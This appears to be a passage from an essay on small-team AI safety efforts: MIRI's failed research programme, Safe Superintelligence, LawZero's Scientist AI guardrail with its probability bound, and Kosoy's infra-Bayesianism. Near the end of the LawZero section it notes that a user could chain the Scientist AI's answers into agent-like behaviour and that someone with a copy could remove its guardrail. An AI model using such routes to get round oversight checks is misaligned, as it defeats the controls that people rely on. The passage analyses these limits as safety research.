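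By early 2024, according to a footnote in Bourgon's update, MIRI's two most senior researchers, Soares and Yudkowsky, thought humanity should not attempt to solve alignment at its present level of intelligence. They preferred to make people more intelligent first, perhaps by copying human minds into computers. MIRI had already worried in 2012 that almost nobody was good enough to join its team. In another footnote, one member of staff disagreed with the new priorities and argued that research was still what MIRI could do best.

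A lack of money did not force the change. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports gifts of $10 million and $2.9 million on top of a $3.4 million fundraiser, which together roughly tripled the institute's reserves. MIRI still supports a small amount of alignment research, but it plans to spend most of this money on warning people and on policy.

### Four explanations for the failure

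Soares gave three possible reasons the 2017 project failed: his team carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He also said the work had gone too slowly for the time that might be left.

For years MIRI was smaller than the team of ten in its own plan, with one full-time researcher in 2013 and four in 2015. It later grew, and its spending in 2020 was about six times its 2014 donations, but the larger team did not succeed either. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky said that more money mostly produced more low-quality work, although he thought something might go right with ten more researchers like Paul Christiano. This suggests that MIRI was short of a rare kind of researcher, which is much harder to fix than a general shortage of staff.

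One possible explanation for the lack of success is that researchers had too little time. The main attempt ran from 2017 to 2020. The seL4 team needed a little over four years to design and verify a small kernel, even though engineers already knew what a kernel should do. Giving up on a new foundation for AI after about the same time is weak evidence of what 20 years of work could achieve. MIRI's turn to policy fits this explanation, because a halt to AI development would give researchers more time.

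MIRI's mistake may have been to look for a replacement for gradient descent during the years in which gradient descent produced most of the progress in AI. If so, a new team should work on neural networks and accept a weaker guarantee. MIRI would also have struggled to turn a better method into a competitive AI. Even if it had spent its 2020 budget every year from 2019 to 2024, the total would have been $46 million, less than the $62 million needed to rent hardware for the largest Llama 3 training run.

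Perhaps no team of any size can find a theory of intelligence that is clear enough for a safety proof and good enough to build an AI from. If so, a second team would also fail, no matter how much funding it had.

The published record fits all four explanations, and MIRI's secrecy makes it much harder to choose between them. If MIRI had released its code and failed designs, other researchers could have looked for where the work went wrong. Without that material, a future team might unknowingly repeat the same mistake.

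How much the failure should change someone's mind also depends on what they expected of MIRI. Suppose a person gave a 20 per cent chance that a small team could succeed at all, and thought that if it was possible, MIRI itself had a 25 per cent chance of doing it. After MIRI's failure, the chance that a small team could succeed falls only to

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) = 0.16,

or 16 per cent. Someone who thought MIRI had an 80 per cent chance if the task was possible should drop to about 5 per cent. MIRI's failure is therefore bad news mainly for people who had thought MIRI was very likely to succeed.

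### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly the chief scientist of OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. In their founding statement, they said the company's one goal and one product would be a safe superintelligence, and promised to keep the team small and free from the distraction of ordinary products. The plan resembles the Singularity Institute's, but with far more money behind it. Reuters reported in September 2024 that the company had ten employees and had raised $1 billion. By spring 2025 it had about 20 employees and, according to press reports, had raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Gross left for Meta that summer.

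The founders said they would develop safety and capabilities together, as engineering and scientific problems, and keep safety ahead. They did not promise a proof of safety. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that current models generalise much worse than people do, and that his company was investigating ideas about why, which he declined to describe. He thought an AI that cares about all sentient life might be easier to build than one that cares only about humans, but did not say how anyone could check that an AI had this goal.

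Sutskever also argued that his company was less outmatched in research than budgets suggested, because larger rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers and develop products. This argument is reasonable for testing a new idea but weaker for building the final system, which may need a training run as large as anyone else's.

By the end of 2025 the company had released no model and no account of its safety method. Its funding shows that investors will give billions to a team of about 20 with the right founder, so a lack of money is no longer a sufficient reason to dismiss small teams. We can't yet tell from the funding whether such a team can build a general AI, still less whether it could prove that AI safe. The investors will presumably want a return, and Yudkowsky thought that kind of pressure made it hard to stop.

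### LawZero and the Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. It began with about $30 million from donors and more than a dozen researchers. Unlike Safe Superintelligence, it has published a fairly detailed account of what it wants to build and what it hopes to guarantee.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, called the Scientist AI. It is *non-agentic*, meaning that it answers questions without preferring any outcome or pursuing goals in the world. One part proposes theories that could explain the available data and weights each by its probability. The other part uses all the theories to answer a question with a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain.

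People could use the Scientist AI to do research, or as a guardrail for another AI that does act. Before each action, the guardrail would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if that chance was above a limit. Dalrymple's gate for the power grid is similar, but it requires a proof instead of an estimate.

Averaging over theories can hide a danger. Suppose an AI is about to switch on a heater. Under one theory, with a weight of 99.9 per cent, the thermometer works and the chance of overheating the room is 0.01 per cent. Under another, with a weight of 0.1 per cent, the thermometer is stuck and the chance is 20 per cent. The average is only about 0.03 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent would allow the action even if the thermometer is stuck and the true chance is 20 per cent.

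Bengio, Cohen and colleagues had worked on this problem in an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Suppose the true theory starts with weight *p*₀, and choose a small number *a*. As data comes in, the weight of the true theory can fall by bad luck, but

with probability at least 1 − *a*, it never falls below *a* × *p*₀.

This is because the true theory's weight can fall this far only if the weighted average of the probabilities that all the theories give the data exceeds 1/*a* times the probability that the true theory gives it. When the data comes from the true theory, the chance that this ever happens is at most *a*.

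A cautious guardrail therefore takes every theory with a weight of at least *a* × *p*₀ and uses the one that gives the highest chance of harm. If that chance is below the limit, so is the real chance, except in the unlucky cases covered by *a*. In the heater example, if *p*₀ and *a* are both one in a hundred, the cutoff is one in 10,000. The theory that the thermometer is stuck has a weight above the cutoff, so the guardrail uses its figure of 20 per cent and blocks the heater until someone checks the thermometer.

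This is a mathematical guarantee, and unlike a proof that uses a single world model, it doesn't require people to know which theory is true. A lower cutoff is safer, but it includes more strange theories, and one of them may predict disaster from almost anything the AI could do. The guardrail might then block so much that people would switch it off.

The guarantee also assumes that the true theory is on the list, that someone has defined "harm", and that the machine calculates the weights correctly. There are far too many possible theories to calculate the weights exactly, so LawZero would train neural networks to approximate the answer. Bengio and his colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. But nobody can yet prove how far off a large network's answer is in a new situation, so the bound is much less certain for the real system than in the theorem.

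Leaving out a goal is also not enough to keep the system non-agentic. A user could ask which action is most likely to make money, take that action, report the result and ask again. Together, the user and the Scientist AI would then behave like an agent, even though the Scientist AI only answers questions. LawZero plans to limit this with a guardrail, but someone with a copy of the system could remove the guardrail.

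In January 2026 Bengio told *Fortune* that this line of work had made him much more optimistic. By then LawZero had published theory and plans but had not released a working Scientist AI. It is keeping neural networks and looking for a limit on the risk, which is the lesson to draw if MIRI took the wrong approach. A useful guardrail would be a real achievement for a team of this size, even if other companies built the AI behind it.

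### From theory to a system

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who worked with MIRI, has been studying what an AI should do when none of the theories it considers is true. MIRI named her theory, *infra-Bayesianism*, one of its two most interesting pieces of public work in 2020. An ordinary theory gives a probability to everything the AI might observe, but an infra-Bayesian theory can leave some of these probabilities unspecified. The AI then prepares for the worst case the theory allows. For instance, it could learn that every second card in a deck is red without a theory about the others.

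Kosoy still intends to go from mathematics to a working system. The version of her plan published in 2023 was to develop a general theory of agents, use it to find learning algorithms with proved guarantees, and eventually build an AI that works out what its user wants and helps to bring it about. Of the plans still being pursued, hers is probably the closest to the original Friendly AI plan. Her published results are mostly theorems, and the algorithms she needs must also be fast enough to compete with neural networks. Because she publishes her work, unlike MIRI with its undisclosed project, other mathematicians can see where she is stuck and try to help.
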